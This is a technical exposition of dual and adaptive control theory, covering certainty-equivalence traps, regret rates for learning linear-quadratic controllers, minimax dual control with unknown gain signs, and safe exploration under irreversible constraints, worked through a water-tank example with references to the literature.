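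Large disturbances can make probing unnecessary. In the last case of Norman's second experiment, the gain and the coefficient on the previous state were both 2, so deviations doubled at every step unless the controller acted. The dual and passive rules had almost the same average cost (291.6 and 289.0) and, in one run, almost the same first action (65.161 and 65.151). Bernhardsson's finding that unstable systems need more probing still holds near the target, but here the first correction was so large that it revealed nearly everything a deliberate probe could have.

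## Can a controller learn enough without deliberate probing?

A long horizon gives a passive controller time to learn by accident, but time doesn't help if its data cannot answer the question that matters. Suppose the tank operator knows neither coefficient in x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) + noise, and corrects every deviation by half a turn per centimetre, so that u = −0.5x. If a = 1 and b = 1, the level follows

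x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + noise

It follows the same equation if a = 0.75 and b = 0.5, or if a and b are any other pair with a − 0.5b = 0.5. However long she kept records, they would fit all these pairs equally well, as in the quiet period before a burst.

She could tell the two systems apart by using a second rule for a while. If she corrected by only 0.3 turns per centimetre, 70 percent of each deviation would remain a minute later in the first system and 60 percent in the second. Control theorists call the difficulty the closed-loop identification problem, because the feedback rule closes a loop from the output back to the input. How much it matters depends on what she needs the estimates for.

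### Wrong estimates that give the right rule

Polderman (1989), in *Adaptive control & identification*, gives an example without noise. The controller must bring the output to zero, and (a, b) is known to be either (2, 2) or (1, 1). The true values are (1, 1), but the controller assumes (2, 2) and so chooses u = −x. The output goes to zero and stays there, as the wrong model predicted, so the controller never detects the error. The error doesn't affect the control, because both models call for the same action.

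The same thing happens whenever turning the valve carries no penalty. The certainty-equivalent rule then aims to make the next expected deviation zero. If the estimates have settled, the predictions must be right on average, so the next expected deviation really is zero, and only the correct rule achieves that. Similarly, Åström and Wittenmark proved in 1973 that if the estimates in their self-tuning regulator converge, even to wrong values, the variance of the output falls to its minimum. They did not prove that the estimates converge, but later researchers did for versions of the algorithm. In one version, Polderman recounts, the estimates approach a random multiple of the true parameters, just as (2, 2) is a multiple of (1, 1).

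Polderman cites an ore crusher as an example of adaptive control. Its fixed controller used only 77 percent of the machine's capacity because it had to allow for the worst case. An adaptive controller raised this to 91 percent.

He also proves that wrong estimates are harmless in pole placement, where the designer specifies how quickly deviations should die out. If the model predicts that half of each deviation will remain after a minute, and half does, the controller has met the specification even if its model is wrong.

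### Wrong estimates that give the wrong rule

A penalty on turning the valve changes this, because the operator must then weigh deviations against effort, and the right balance depends on a and b separately. Over a long horizon, the best rule for known coefficients is u = −L·x, with

L = a·b·p / (U + b²·p)

p = 1 + a²·p·U / (U + b²·p)

where p times the noise variance Q is the average cost per step. Take U = 2, as Polderman does in one example, and Q = 1. For the system (1, 1), p is 2 and the best L is 0.5. For (0.75, 0.5), p is about 1.84 and the best L is about 0.28, since deviations fade partly on their own and a weak valve is less worth turning.

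Suppose the truth is (0.75, 0.5) but the operator's estimate is (1, 1). She uses half a turn per centimetre, and the level behaves exactly as she expects, so she has no reason to revise her estimate. Her loss is 2 per minute instead of 1.84, about 9 percent too much, for as long as she runs the tank.

The opposite mistake would correct itself. If the truth were (1, 1) and she believed (0.75, 0.5), she would use 0.28 turns per centimetre and expect 61 percent of each deviation to remain. She would soon see from her records that 72 percent remained. But other wrong estimates of the system (1, 1) would go uncorrected. An estimate of (0.86, 0.65) would lead her to use 0.4 turns, and (1.28, 1.47) would lead her to use 0.6. In both cases her predictions would agree with what she sees. For every rule between zero and one turn per centimetre, there is one pair of coefficients that makes the rule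 look optimal and that data collected under the rule would never contradict.

Lin, Kumar and Seidman proved in 1985 that in such first-order problems, a certainty-equivalent controller can settle on the optimal rule only if its estimates are correct. Polderman extended the result to linear systems of any order, showing that only a negligible part of the estimates at which the controller could settle give the optimal rule. His theorem applies to systems without noise and doesn't establish how often a particular algorithm settles on a suboptimal rule.

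Borkar and Varaiya described the problem in 1979 for systems that jump at random among a finite number of states. At each step, their controller picked the most likely of a few candidate models and applied the best rule for that model. They showed that the controller could settle on a wrong model whose predictions were correct under the rule it was using.

Polderman's simplest example has no dynamics. A gambler plays each of two slot machines ten times, then always plays the one with the better record. If the better machine pays 30 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, there is a 2.5 percent chance that the better one pays nothing in its ten trials while the other pays at least once. The gambler then plays the worse machine forever, because the better machine's record can't improve unless someone plays it.

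Limits on the actions can keep a controller from learning enough, even when actions carry no penalty. In 1982, Lai and Robbins studied a plant whose output is an unknown constant plus an unknown slope times the setting, plus noise. At each step, the controller fits a line to all its data by least squares and chooses the setting where the line meets the target, or the nearest allowed setting if that one is not allowed. They proved that the controller gets stuck at a wrong setting with positive probability.

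Suppose, for example, that the output equals the setting plus noise, the target is 0, and settings must lie between −1 and 1. The controller first tries 0.5, and noise makes the output 2. It then tries 1, where the output averages 1. The fitted line falls from 2 to 1 and would reach zero at a setting of 1.5, so the controller chooses 1 again. More readings at 1 confirm that the output there is about 1, but they don't correct the bad reading at 0.5. As long as the average of the readings at 1 stays between 0 and 2, the controller keeps choosing 1, even though the correct setting is 0. The argument for the self-tuning regulator fails here because the limit prevents the controller from using the setting it calculates to be best, so the controller's predictions can be right while the output misses the target.

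### Giving up on learning for good reasons

All these controllers get stuck because they do not account for the value of experimenting. Easley and Kiefer showed in 1988 that a controller that does account for it, and plans optimally, may also stop learning too soon. In their model, where later losses count for less than earlier ones, the controller's beliefs always converge, but not necessarily to the truth.

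Suppose a manager's usual setting costs 1 a day. Another setting has a 10 percent chance of costing 0 a day and a 90 percent chance of costing 3, and one trial would show which. The trial has an expected cost of 2.7, which is 1.7 more than the usual setting, but it gives her a 10 percent chance of saving 1 on every later day. If each day counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, those savings would be worth 9, for an expected value of 0.9. That is less than 1.7, so she should not run the trial. If the factor is 0.95, the savings would be worth 19, and their expected value of 1.9 is enough to justify the trial.

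With the lower discount factor, one in ten such managers will use the worse setting forever without having made a mistake. This can be justified only if future costs are discounted. If only the long-run average cost counts, an experiment of limited length doesn't change that average, so a controller that settles on a bad rule has failed.

### Preferring the model that promises a lower cost

In the linear-quadratic problem, a controller trapped by a wrong estimate always overestimates the lowest cost it could achieve, and a designer can exploit this. Once the estimate has settled, the real system behaves as the estimate predicts, so the predicted cost equals the actual cost, which can't be lower than the true optimum. In the example, the false model (1, 1) predicts a cost of 2 when 1.84 is possible.

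Kumar and Becker used this idea in 1982 for systems with finitely many states, and Campi and Kumar applied it in 1998 to linear-quadratic problems with Gaussian noise. Their cost-biased controller chooses the model that minimizes

misfit to the data + w(t)·(lowest cost the model promises)

The weight w(t) grows without limit, but more slowly than the misfit of a model that the data contradict, so the controller eventually rejects such a model despite the bias. Among models that fit equally well, the bias selects the one with the lowest predicted cost.

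If the truth is (0.75, 0.5), the bias favors it over (1, 1), and the operator switches to the right rule. If the truth is (1, 1), the bias at first favors (0.75, 0.5), which predicts better control than she can achieve. She tries 0.28 turns, incurs a loss of about 2.4 per minute instead of 2, and finds that deviations fade more slowly than the model predicted. The new data refute the model, and she returns to half a turn. Acting on the promising model either works or produces evidence against it, so the controller experiments without adding a deliberate disturbance.

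Researchers in machine learning call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. The early results guaranteed the best average cost in the limit but did not show how much extra cost the controller would incur while learning.

### What random probing costs

Regret measures that loss. It is the extra cost a learning controller pays compared with one that knew the parameters from the start:

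regret after T steps = total cost − T·(lowest average cost per step)

An operator stuck with the wrong rule in the first example loses 0.16 every minute, so her regret grows in proportion to T. To escape the trap, she can add a small random turn r(k) to each correction. The level then follows

x(k+1) = c·x(k) + b·r(k) + noise, where c = a − b·L

She learns c from the ordinary movement of the level, whether or not she probes. She learns b only from the response to her random turns, and the variance of her estimate of b is roughly Q divided by the sum of the variances of those turns so far.

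The random turns should shrink over time, but not too fast. If their variance stayed at v, they would add a fixed amount to the cost of every minute (4v for the system (1, 1) with U = 2), and regret would grow in proportion to T. If the variance fell as 1/t, its sum over the first t minutes would grow only as the logarithm of t, and the operator would learn b so slowly that her regret would grow almost as fast as T.

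A variance of about 1/√t at step t balances the two losses. The sum of these variances grows as √t, so the variance of the estimate of b also falls as 1/√t. The loss from a slightly wrong rule is proportional to the square of the error, because the loss curve is flat at its lowest point. Both losses per step therefore shrink as 1/√t, and adding up 1/√t over T steps gives about 2√T.

For the system (1, 1), once the estimates are close to the truth, the best variance for the random turns is about 0.2/√t and the regret is roughly 3.3√T. That is 330 over 10,000 minutes, or 1.6 percent of the total cost, and 0.16 percent over a million minutes. By minute 10,000, the random turns have a standard deviation of about 0.045, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary corrections.

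Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that the loss grows with the square of the estimation error in linear-quadratic problems with many variables, including those with noisy measurements of the state. Earlier work by Dean and colleagues had used a controller designed to be robust to model errors, with a guaranteed loss proportional to the error. The best balance between probing and control then gives a regret of order T^(2/3). For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. Ignoring the uncertainty gives a better guarantee than allowing for it, provided the error is already small. Mania and colleagues point out that the robust controller can handle larger errors before it loses control of the system.

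### Why no controller can do much better

Many learning problems with squared costs allow regret that grows only as the logarithm of T, and some researchers had conjectured that this one would too. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, showed that it does not. (LQR stands for linear quadratic regulator, the best rule for a linear-quadratic problem with a fully measured state.)

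The proof uses the closed-loop identification problem. It compares the system (1, 1) with a neighbor on the hidden line, (1 + 0.5d, 1 + d). A controller that always uses half a turn per centimetre can't tell them apart. To distinguish them, it must deviate from that rule until its squared deviations total about 1/d² squared turns, which adds a loss of the same order. If it doesn't, it will use nearly the same rule on both systems, although their best rules differ by an amount proportional to d. It then loses an amount proportional to d²·T on at least one of them. When d is about T^(−1/4), both losses are of order √T, so the controller can't avoid a loss of that order.

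The result covers every algorithm, however much it computes, but some algorithms can still have lower regret on particular systems. For example, a controller that always uses half a turn has no regret if the system happens to be (1, 1), but it fails on neighboring systems.

Simchowitz and Foster also proved that certainty equivalence with random input reaches this limit. With d_u inputs and d_x state variables, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the lowest possible regret has the order

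√(d_u²·d_x·T)

Doubling the number of inputs doubles the regret, the performance lost by not knowing the system in advance, while doubling the number of state variables raises it by about 41 percent. The algorithm works in rounds, each twice as long as the last. At the start of a round, it estimates the system by least squares and computes the control rule that would be best if the estimate were correct. It follows that rule for the whole round, adding random input whose variance shrinks as the rounds get longer. The algorithm learns most of what it needs from ordinary noise, so the random input only has to supply the information that is missing under feedback alone.

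More selective exploration may reduce regret, but it doesn't improve the order of growth. In *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards*, Bartos, Lee and colleagues (2026) reduce the penalties on states and inputs in the directions where the controller has little data. The modified problem is usually still an ordinary linear-quadratic one, so it is much easier to solve than the problems in earlier optimistic methods. They prove a regret of order √T. In simulations of an aircraft and a drone over 200 steps, they report that their controller needed less data to learn than random probing did.

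### When ordinary control reveals enough

The √T limit applies when feedback hides something that affects the best rule. It doesn't apply if the operator knows that b = 1 and has to learn only a. She can estimate the fraction c of each deviation that remains from her ordinary records, then calculate a = c + b·L. The variance of her estimate falls as 1/t without any probing, and her total loss grows in proportion to ln T. For the system (1, 1) with U = 2, her regret is about 2.8·ln T, or 26 after 10,000 minutes instead of 330.

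If she knows a and must learn b, she can calculate b = (a − c)/L, as long as L isn't zero. *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (Liu, 2026) credits Jedra and Proutiere (2022) with the general versions of both results. Given a rule that stabilizes the system, regret can be logarithmic if the controller knows how its inputs affect the state. It can also be logarithmic if the controller knows how the state evolves by itself and its best rule uses the inputs in enough independent ways.

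A tank with two valves shows why the last condition is necessary. Suppose the operator knows a but neither valve's gain, and the best rule turns the two valves in a fixed ratio. Her records then show only the valves' combined effect. The best ratio depends on which valve is stronger, so she has to vary the ratio to learn which one is, and her regret is again of order √T.

Ziemann and Sandberg gave a general test in 2021. They call an optimal rule uninformative if some small change in the parameters would change which rule is best without affecting the data that the current rule produces. If the optimal rule is uninformative, regret is at least of order √T. In the tank with both coefficients unknown, moving along the hidden line is such a change.

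Liu asks what happens when the controller knows a fixed, bounded set of models that contains the truth. For any two models in the set, he measures three squared differences: g between their best control rules, h between their responses to an input, and d between the statistics of their prediction errors when the controller uses the best rule for one of them. The information available for separating the models is

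d + g·h

The controller gets the first part free, from ordinary control. The second part comes from departing from the best rule, and a departure of squared size g reveals g·h. Let ρ be the smallest power, 1 or above, for which this information is always at least some constant times g^ρ. If ρ = 1, regret is logarithmic. If ρ is larger, regret grows as

T^(1 − 1/ρ)

The power of T comes from the hardest pair of models. After T steps, the controller can't reliably separate two models for which T·g^ρ is below about 1, so g for such a pair can still be about T^(−1/ρ). The loss from using the wrong rule for T steps is then about T·g, or T^(1−1/ρ). On the hidden line, d is zero and g and h are both proportional to the squared distance between the models. The information is therefore proportional to g², so ρ = 2 and the loss is again about √T.

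The other cases cover a wide range:

| What is unknown | Growth of regret | Growth factor at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Only noise levels, when the best action is always zero | Bounded | 1 |
| A coefficient whose square, but not its sign, affects the data and the best rule | ln T | 14 |
| How a measured disturbance and the input affect the output, within a small known range | T^(1/3) | 100 |
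| Both coefficients of the tank | √T | 1,000 |
| The effect of a disturbance on a quantity that adds to the cost but that nobody measures | T | 1,000,000 |

In the second case, the controller never learns the sign and loses nothing by it. In the third, the best rule is proportional to a·b/(1 + b²), with b close to 1. The fraction b/(1 + b²) peaks at b = 1, so small changes in b near 1 barely affect it. The best actions for two models with clearly different gains can therefore be almost the same, and a small probe is enough to tell the models apart. If the cost function depends only on measured outputs and inputs, the power of growth never exceeds one half, so linear growth is impossible. When an engineer can specify the set of models exactly, Liu's procedure determines the growth rate before she collects any data.

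### The first steps

These theorems are compatible with the experiments in which a dual controller did far better than certainty equivalence, because they concern only how fast the loss grows over a long run. A growth rate leaves out any loss that stays fixed as T increases, such as the loss from the first few minutes, even if it is enormous. It also leaves out constant factors, so two controllers with regrets of 3√T and 300√T have the same growth rate.

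The long-run analysis applies only once the controller has the system under control. Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm starts with a stabilizing rule, one that keeps deviations from growing without limit, and uses it until the algorithm's estimates are accurate enough to provide a replacement. Bartos and colleagues assume an initial estimate good enough to provide a stabilizing rule. Simchowitz and Foster's main theorem on certainty equivalence requires estimates within 1/(54·p⁵) of the true values. For the system (1, 1) with U = 1, p is about 1.62, so both coefficients must be right to within 0.0017.

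That requirement is much stricter than this system needs. If the operator knows that a = 1, any positive estimate of b gives a stabilizing rule. But if she has the direction of the valve wrong and believes that b = −1, every correction makes the deviation 1.62 times as large. Unless she revises her estimate, the deviation is more than 120 times its original size after ten minutes. She will revise it, because such large movements are very informative. The tank may have overflowed by then, but that doesn't affect the growth rate.

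No single margin of error can be safe for every system, either. Mania and colleagues compare two almost identical systems with a = 1, one with a tiny gain and one with no gain. No rule can stabilize the second. The smaller the gain, the more accurately the controller has to know it before the theorem applies, and cautious control also turns off when the gain is near zero.

Liu's controller can start without a stabilizing rule. It sends test pulses into the system, uses the responses to select a group of candidate models, and restarts with larger pulses if the output or the planned input exceeds a limit. This adds at most a multiple of ln T to the regret, but the multiple depends on the set of models, and the early pulses can be large.

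*Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (Umenberger and Schön, 2019) addresses the opening phase with a controller that minimizes the cost predicted by its best estimate, but considers only rules that would stabilize every model that is still plausible. The controller plans two phases together. In the first, it directs its exploration at the parameters whose uncertainty prevents it from using the certainty-equivalent rule in the second. Once the plausible models are similar enough, that rule stabilizes all of them and the controller can use it.

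Simple random probing is therefore nearly the best policy for an operator who already has a safe rule and will run the same tank for years. But Bar-Shalom's interceptor ran for only 20 steps, too few for a growth rate to be meaningful.

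## How should a controller probe when it has no probabilities?

Over a run as short as the interceptor's, the Bayesian optimum would determine how much to probe, but only if the controller's prior is right. The operator with the refitted valve assumed that both directions were equally likely. If she has no records of how often fitters reverse a valve, that assumption is a guess, and the rest of her calculation depends on it.

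A controller that starts with a confident but wrong guess can need a lot of exploration to correct it. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) gives the example of choosing among eight doses of fluorouracil, a cancer drug. The prior puts 80 percent on a dose that is wrong for this patient and divides the rest equally among the other seven, so the evidence for the right dose has to overcome odds of 28 to 1. This can happen when a model built from population data leaves out the patient's enzyme deficiency. The paper derives the minimum exploration needed with such a prior, using only the prior's weights, the loss from a wrong dose and the certainty required.

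Small errors in the prior do limited damage when the controller uses Thompson sampling, which means drawing one model at random from its belief and acting as if that model were true. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) proves that if two priors never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any event, the expected total rewards over T steps differ by at most about T²·ε. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the totals over 1,000 steps can't differ by more than 1,000 anyway, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.001.

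### A game against the worst case

A designer without a prior can prepare for the worst possibility instead of averaging over all of them. The running model keeps its form, but an opponent now chooses the disturbance w(k) that replaces the random noise:

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) + w(k)

The opponent also chooses the unknown parameters, within limits that the designer knows, and can't change them later. Starting from x = 0, the controller must ensure that

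sum of [x(k)² + U·u(k)²] ≤ γ² · sum of w(k)²

The sum on the right is the energy of the disturbances. The controller can't guarantee a low cost, because the opponent can make the disturbances arbitrarily large, but it can guarantee that the cost will be at most γ² times their energy. A smaller γ makes this guarantee stronger. Engineers call γ a gain too, but this report calls it the amplification to distinguish it from b.

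*Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (Kjellqvist, 2024) traces worst-case control of uncertain systems to Witsenhausen's 1966 doctoral thesis, and the name "minimax adaptive control" to a 1994 paper by Didinsky and Başar. Kjellqvist also explains that γ matters for modelling errors as well as disturbances. If the model leaves out part of the real plant, the loop stays stable as long as the amplification of the missing part is below 1/γ.

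If the valve's effect is known and turning it carries no penalty, the operator can cancel the tank's whole deviation every minute. That leaves only the latest disturbance, so γ = 1.

### A valve with an unknown direction

Now suppose that b is +1 or −1 and the opponent decides which. Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, shows that the smallest possible amplification is

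γ = α + √(1 + α²)

where α is the size of a. For the tank, α = 1 and γ is about 2.41, so the operator can promise a cost of at most 5.83 times the disturbance energy, compared with 1 if she knew the direction. Glenn Vinnicombe had proved in 2004 that a controller could achieve this amplification in one dimension, and had conjectured that none could do better. Rantzer proved the conjecture.

To apply the optimal rule, the operator keeps a running score of the evidence:

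S = sum of u(k)·[x(k+1) − a·x(k)]

The score rises when the water moves in the direction of her turn and falls when it moves the other way. The Bayesian calculation used the same product, divided by the noise variance, but now there is no variance to divide by. For the tank, the rule comes down to two cases:

- If S is at least 0.21·x² in size, she takes its sign as the valve's direction and corrects the whole deviation.
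- Otherwise, she chooses the turn at random, with a mean of −4.83·S/x and a mean square of x².

The simplest way to meet the second condition is to toss a weighted coin between x turns one way and x turns the other. Suppose the water is three centimetres too high and she has no evidence. The coin is then fair, and these are her prospects for the next minute if the opponent adds no disturbance:

| Action | Expected squared miss if b = 1 | Expected squared miss if b = −1 | Squared turn |
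|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the valve shut | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Three turns out | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Fair coin, three turns in or out | 18 | 18 | 9 |

If she always began with three turns out, the opponent would choose b = −1 and the level would double. If she always began with three turns in, it would choose b = 1. It can't exploit a coin toss, because it has to fix the valve's direction beforehand. The coin therefore gives her the same information as a fixed turn and halves the worst expected squared miss. Once she has some evidence, she weights the coin so that the opponent does equally well with either direction. For example, a score of 1 gives a 77 percent chance of three turns out.

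After the toss, S is 9 whichever way the coin fell. The water is either at the mark or six centimetres above it. In the second case, S exceeds the threshold of about 7.5, so her next turn corrects the whole error. The opponent can hide the valve's effect only by canceling it with a disturbance of three centimetres, which raises her permitted cost by about 52.

A Bayesian operator who gives each direction an even chance doesn't need to toss a coin, since both first turns have the same expected cost. Randomizing helps only against an opponent who can exploit a predictable choice. The guarantee from randomizing applies only to the expected cost, so an unlucky toss can still make a particular run worse.

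Rantzer's theorem covers any number of state variables, provided there are as many inputs. The controller knows that the state matrix stretches every state by the same factor α, but not how the matrix turns each state. It also knows the effect of the inputs except for a common sign. In simulations with 10 and 100 state variables, the controller brought the system onto a moving target after almost exactly 10 and 100 steps respectively, when it had enough data to estimate every direction. Its estimate of the matrix then improved more slowly, because good control produced less informative data.

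The paper's proof of the general rule leaves the details of two inequalities for later. Both follow immediately if the controller knows a and only the sign of b is unknown, as in the tank. The theorem also requires exact measurements of the whole state and no penalty on the inputs.

### A tighter promise requires more probing

With a penalty on actions, the amount of probing can depend on how strong a guarantee the designer wants. In lecture slides, Rantzer considers a = 1.5, b = ±1 and U = 1, without randomization. For γ = 6.72, the controller can act on its best guess of the sign of b, using an action of 0.63 times the deviation. For γ = 5.8, it has to use 1.3 times the deviation while the score is smaller than x², and can return to 0.63 only when the evidence is stronger.

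In *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026), the unknown gain can take a whole range of values. The system has one input and several state variables, and a gain vector B describes how the input moves each of them. The controller knows the state matrix A, but knows only two things about B: its length is between 1 and β, and a controller that knew B could meet a set performance target. Rantzer concentrates on B because a controller can observe the effect of A without acting, but can learn B only by using the input.

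At each step, the controller finds the gain vector that would be worst for it given the data so far, and compares this vector with its opposite. If the data favor the worst-case vector strongly enough, the controller acts as if that vector were the true one. Otherwise, it applies a random input with the same mean square as the correction it would have made.

For the tank with U = 0, the theorem guarantees any γ that satisfies

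γ² ≥ (1 + β²)·[1 + 2/(1 − 1/γ²)]

If the valve moves the water by one to two centimetres per turn, in an unknown direction, γ² can be as low as 15.7. If the upper limit is ten centimetres, γ² rises to about 304. The condition is sufficient but not exact. When β = 1, only the direction is unknown, and the formula gives 6.7, although 5.83 is possible. The theorem also applies only if deviations shrink by themselves in every direction but one, so it doesn't cover a system with two independent instabilities.

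Sometimes the controller has to learn a sign repeatedly. Kjellqvist considers an integrator whose sensor shows how far the state is from the target but not on which side, like an antenna that measures only signal strength. When the state reaches the target, the controller loses track of the side. A rule that always moves by 0.7 times the measured distance, toward whichever side the data favor, keeps the amplification below 4.

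### When the best controller never probes

The need to probe is different when the controller knows what its actions do but is uncertain about a. Rantzer (2019) solved such a problem in *Minimax Adaptive Control for State Matrix with Unknown Sign*. For a = ±1, b = 1, U = 1 and γ = 2.13, the slides give an optimal action of 0.354 times the deviation when the evidence about a is strong, less when it is weak, and zero when there is none. The controller can wait because any deviation reveals a as it develops.

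Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, proves a stronger result for a different goal, which is to keep the largest deviation as small as possible. The system is

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

The state starts at zero, no disturbance exceeds 1 in size, and a can be anything between −Δ and Δ. The smallest peak that any controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ. The opponent first pushes the state to 1 or −1, which reveals nothing about a because a was multiplied by zero. It can then choose the extreme value of a and a second disturbance that both push the state in the same direction as the controller's next action.

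The optimal controller keeps track of the interval of values of a that agree with its data and acts as if a were the midpoint. The opponent can't cause a large deviation without revealing a. Suppose Δ = 2. After the first push, the state is 1, the midpoint is 0 and the controller does nothing. If the state then jumps to 3, a must be 2, because no smaller value could have produced the jump. From then on, the controller can keep every deviation within 1. If the state only reaches 2, a lies between 1 and 2. The controller then uses 1.5, and the next deviation is at most 2.

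A probe of size η at the start raises the guaranteed peak by η·Δ, because it moves the state away from zero before the controller has learned anything about a. With Δ = 2, a probe of 0.5 raises the peak from 3 to 4. A controller that experiments first and then fixes its estimate permanently does even worse, with a worst peak of at least 1 + 2Δ when Δ is at least 1. If its experiments are no larger than the disturbances, the opponent can cancel them all, and the worst peak has no limit.

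Ho calls the method consistent model chasing because the controller always uses a model that fits the data and changes it no more than the data require. The method works for much more general systems, but the proof that it is exactly optimal covers only this one-dimensional case. Ho conjectures that with n state variables, the best possible peak grows roughly as Δⁿ.

A controller that doesn't probe can perform poorly by other measures. If Δ = 2, a = 1 and the only disturbance is a first push of one third, the state stays at one third forever. Every value of a between −2 and 2 remains possible, so the midpoint stays at zero and the controller never acts. The peak is harmless, but the total cost grows without limit.

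Ho attributes the contrast with Rantzer's randomized controllers to the criterion, because a controller can make up for the effect of a probe over time under a sum of costs but not under a peak criterion. The kind of unknown also matters. Rantzer's solution for the sign of a uses a sum of costs and still doesn't probe when it has no evidence. If the direction of the valve were unknown, a controller that waited to learn it without probing would wait forever, whatever the criterion.

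### When experimenting does not pay

The best worst-case policy may be to do nothing, even when the controller can learn the unknown only by acting. *Sharp Critical Minimax Laws and No-Learning Thresholds in Continuous-Time Adaptive Control* (Jia, 2026) finds the exact point at which this changes. The controller runs N separate episodes, each starting from zero. Its action u moves the state at a rate of θ·u, with known random noise, and carries a penalty of u²/2. In the simplest case, the controller tries to minimize the final state plus the total penalty. If it knew θ, it would choose u = −θ, but it can learn θ only by acting.

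Jia writes θ as h/N^(1/4), with h between −H and H, and measures regret in units of √N. If the controller never acts, its worst regret is H²/2. For a controller that spends an expected total q on squared actions, in the same units, the worst regret is at least

H²/2 + (1/2 − H²/√2)·q

The first part of the bracket is the regret that acting adds, and the second is the most regret that the resulting knowledge can remove. Both are proportional to q, so when H² is at most 1/√2, experimenting cannot lower the worst-case regret. Over 10,000 episodes, a controller should therefore never act if θ is known to be at most 0.084 in magnitude. Its total regret could reach 35, but no learning rule has a lower worst case.

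Just above the threshold, some randomized experiment helps, but very little. The improvement is of order δ⁴, apart from a logarithmic factor, where δ = √2·H² − 1 measures the excess over the threshold. When θ has d components and the controller still has only one measurement to learn from, the threshold becomes H⁴ = d²/2, so a larger total uncertainty is needed to justify experimenting.

The threshold also depends on the final cost. If that cost is curved, a controller with only one episode can wait until the state happens to reach the point where the cost is steepest before starting a small experiment. Jia's results assume independent restarts and a final cost whose slope is bounded, so they don't cover the tank's squared misses.

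### What replaces the prior

Rantzer's, Ho's and Jia's controllers need no prior, but their designers must specify a bounded set of models. If the true system lies outside the set, the guarantee no longer applies. If the set is too wide, the guarantee becomes weak. For example, raising the tank's largest possible gain from two to ten centimetres per turn raised γ² from 15.7 to 304. The guarantee can also greatly overstate the error under ordinary noise. With a noise variance of 1 and an unknown direction, it allows an average squared miss of 5.83 per minute for as long as the tank runs, although an operator who has learned the direction can bring the average close to 1.

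Worst-case and Bayesian design can lead to the same controller. *Optimal Agnostic Control of Unknown Linear Dynamics in a Bounded Parameter Range* (Carruth, Eggl and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-dimensional system with an unknown coefficient a and looks for the strategy with the smallest worst-case regret. Assuming that the continuous-time version of the Bellman equation can be solved, the paper constructs a prior on a finite number of values of a such that the Bayesian optimal strategy is also the best worst-case strategy. The designer then derives the prior from the problem instead of having to know it.

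*Almost Optimal Agnostic Control of Unknown Linear Dynamics* (Fefferman, 2024) removes the limits on a, so it can be any real number. For any margin above zero, such as one percent, there is a strategy whose worst-case regret is within that margin of the best possible.

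## What if a probe can do irreversible harm?

The tank's squared penalties are finite for every mistake. If the operator turns the valve the wrong way and the water ends up twenty centimetres too high, she incurs a penalty of 400 and corrects the level a minute later. Suppose instead that the rim is ten centimetres above the mark and that an overflow would ruin the machinery below, which no later turn of the valve could undo.

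A heavier penalty for high water gives only partial protection, because a controller that minimizes expected loss still averages over its models. If a model has a probability of one in a thousand and a probe would cause a loss of 1,000 under it, the probe's expected loss rises by only 1. Dynamic programming can include a permanent failure, but the designer then has to decide how large a loss to assign to it and supply a trustworthy probability for the model that predicts it.

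The alternative is to constrain the probability of ever crossing the limit during the whole run to stay below a small number η. This constraint must hold under every model considered possible at the start, however unlikely.

A controller called robust need not have a limit that the state must never cross. In *Robust Dual Control based on Gain Scheduling*, Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues (2020) start from an initial data set and a uniform prior. They guarantee with high probability that squared errors after an experiment stay within a set bound relative to the disturbances, but their design does not include a limit on the state itself.

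### Evidence that comes too late

A constraint of this kind may prevent a controller from collecting the evidence it needs. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) works out when this happens. It defines regret as the reward the controller loses compared with an oracle that knows the true model but obeys the same constraint.

Suppose a machine is either healthy or worn, and a healthy one can safely run much harder. Saligrama defines *commitment* as the first action that leaves no safe way to continue under the feared model, which here is the worn machine. Until then, the controller could still finish the run safely even if the machine were worn. If the machine is worn, commitment leads to a violation, so the controller may commit in that case with probability at most η.

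A safe controller therefore needs strong evidence against wear before it commits. The measurement after the committing action may be very informative, but it comes too late to justify that action. Precommitment information is the most evidence that any safe controller can collect beforehand. This evidence is measured in nats, as the average natural logarithm of how many times more likely the data are under the true model than under the feared one.

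### A device that may be worn

Saligrama's main example is a device that heats up. At each step the controller chooses a command u between 0 and 1 and earns u. The device has some thermal headroom d, the amount of further heating it can stand:

d(t+1) = d(t) − θ·u(t)²

reading = θ·u(t) + noise

The headroom must never fall below zero, it doesn't recover, and the controller can't measure it directly. In this example, θ is 0 for a healthy device and 1 for a worn one. The headroom starts at 2, and the noise variance is 1.

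A controller that knew the device was healthy would always choose u = 1 and earn 10,000 in 10,000 steps. With a worn device, the squares of all the commands can total at most 2. The best plan is then to make every command about 0.014, which earns 141.

A command u yields θ²u²/2 nats of evidence about wear and, if the device is worn, uses θu² of headroom. Both depend on the square of the command, so a unit of headroom buys the same evidence whether the controller spends it on one large command or on thousands of tiny ones. Before commitment, the controller can collect at most

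θ · (initial headroom) / (2 · noise variance)

which is 1 nat here, however long it waits.

The evidence required grows with the number of steps, T. Saligrama sets η at 1/T², so the data must favor a healthy device by odds of roughly T² to 1. The logarithm of those odds is 2·ln T, which is 18.4 nats for 10,000 steps.

If precommitment information never exceeds β nats, Saligrama proves that in the long run the controller loses at least a fraction ½·e^(−β) of what the oracle can gain by committing. With β = 1 this is 18 percent. The exact form of the bound is much stronger in this example:

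| Steps T | Evidence required (nats) | Evidence available (nats) | Highest chance of committing if the device is healthy | Reward lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 1 | 16% | 72 |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 1 | 7% | 9,190 |
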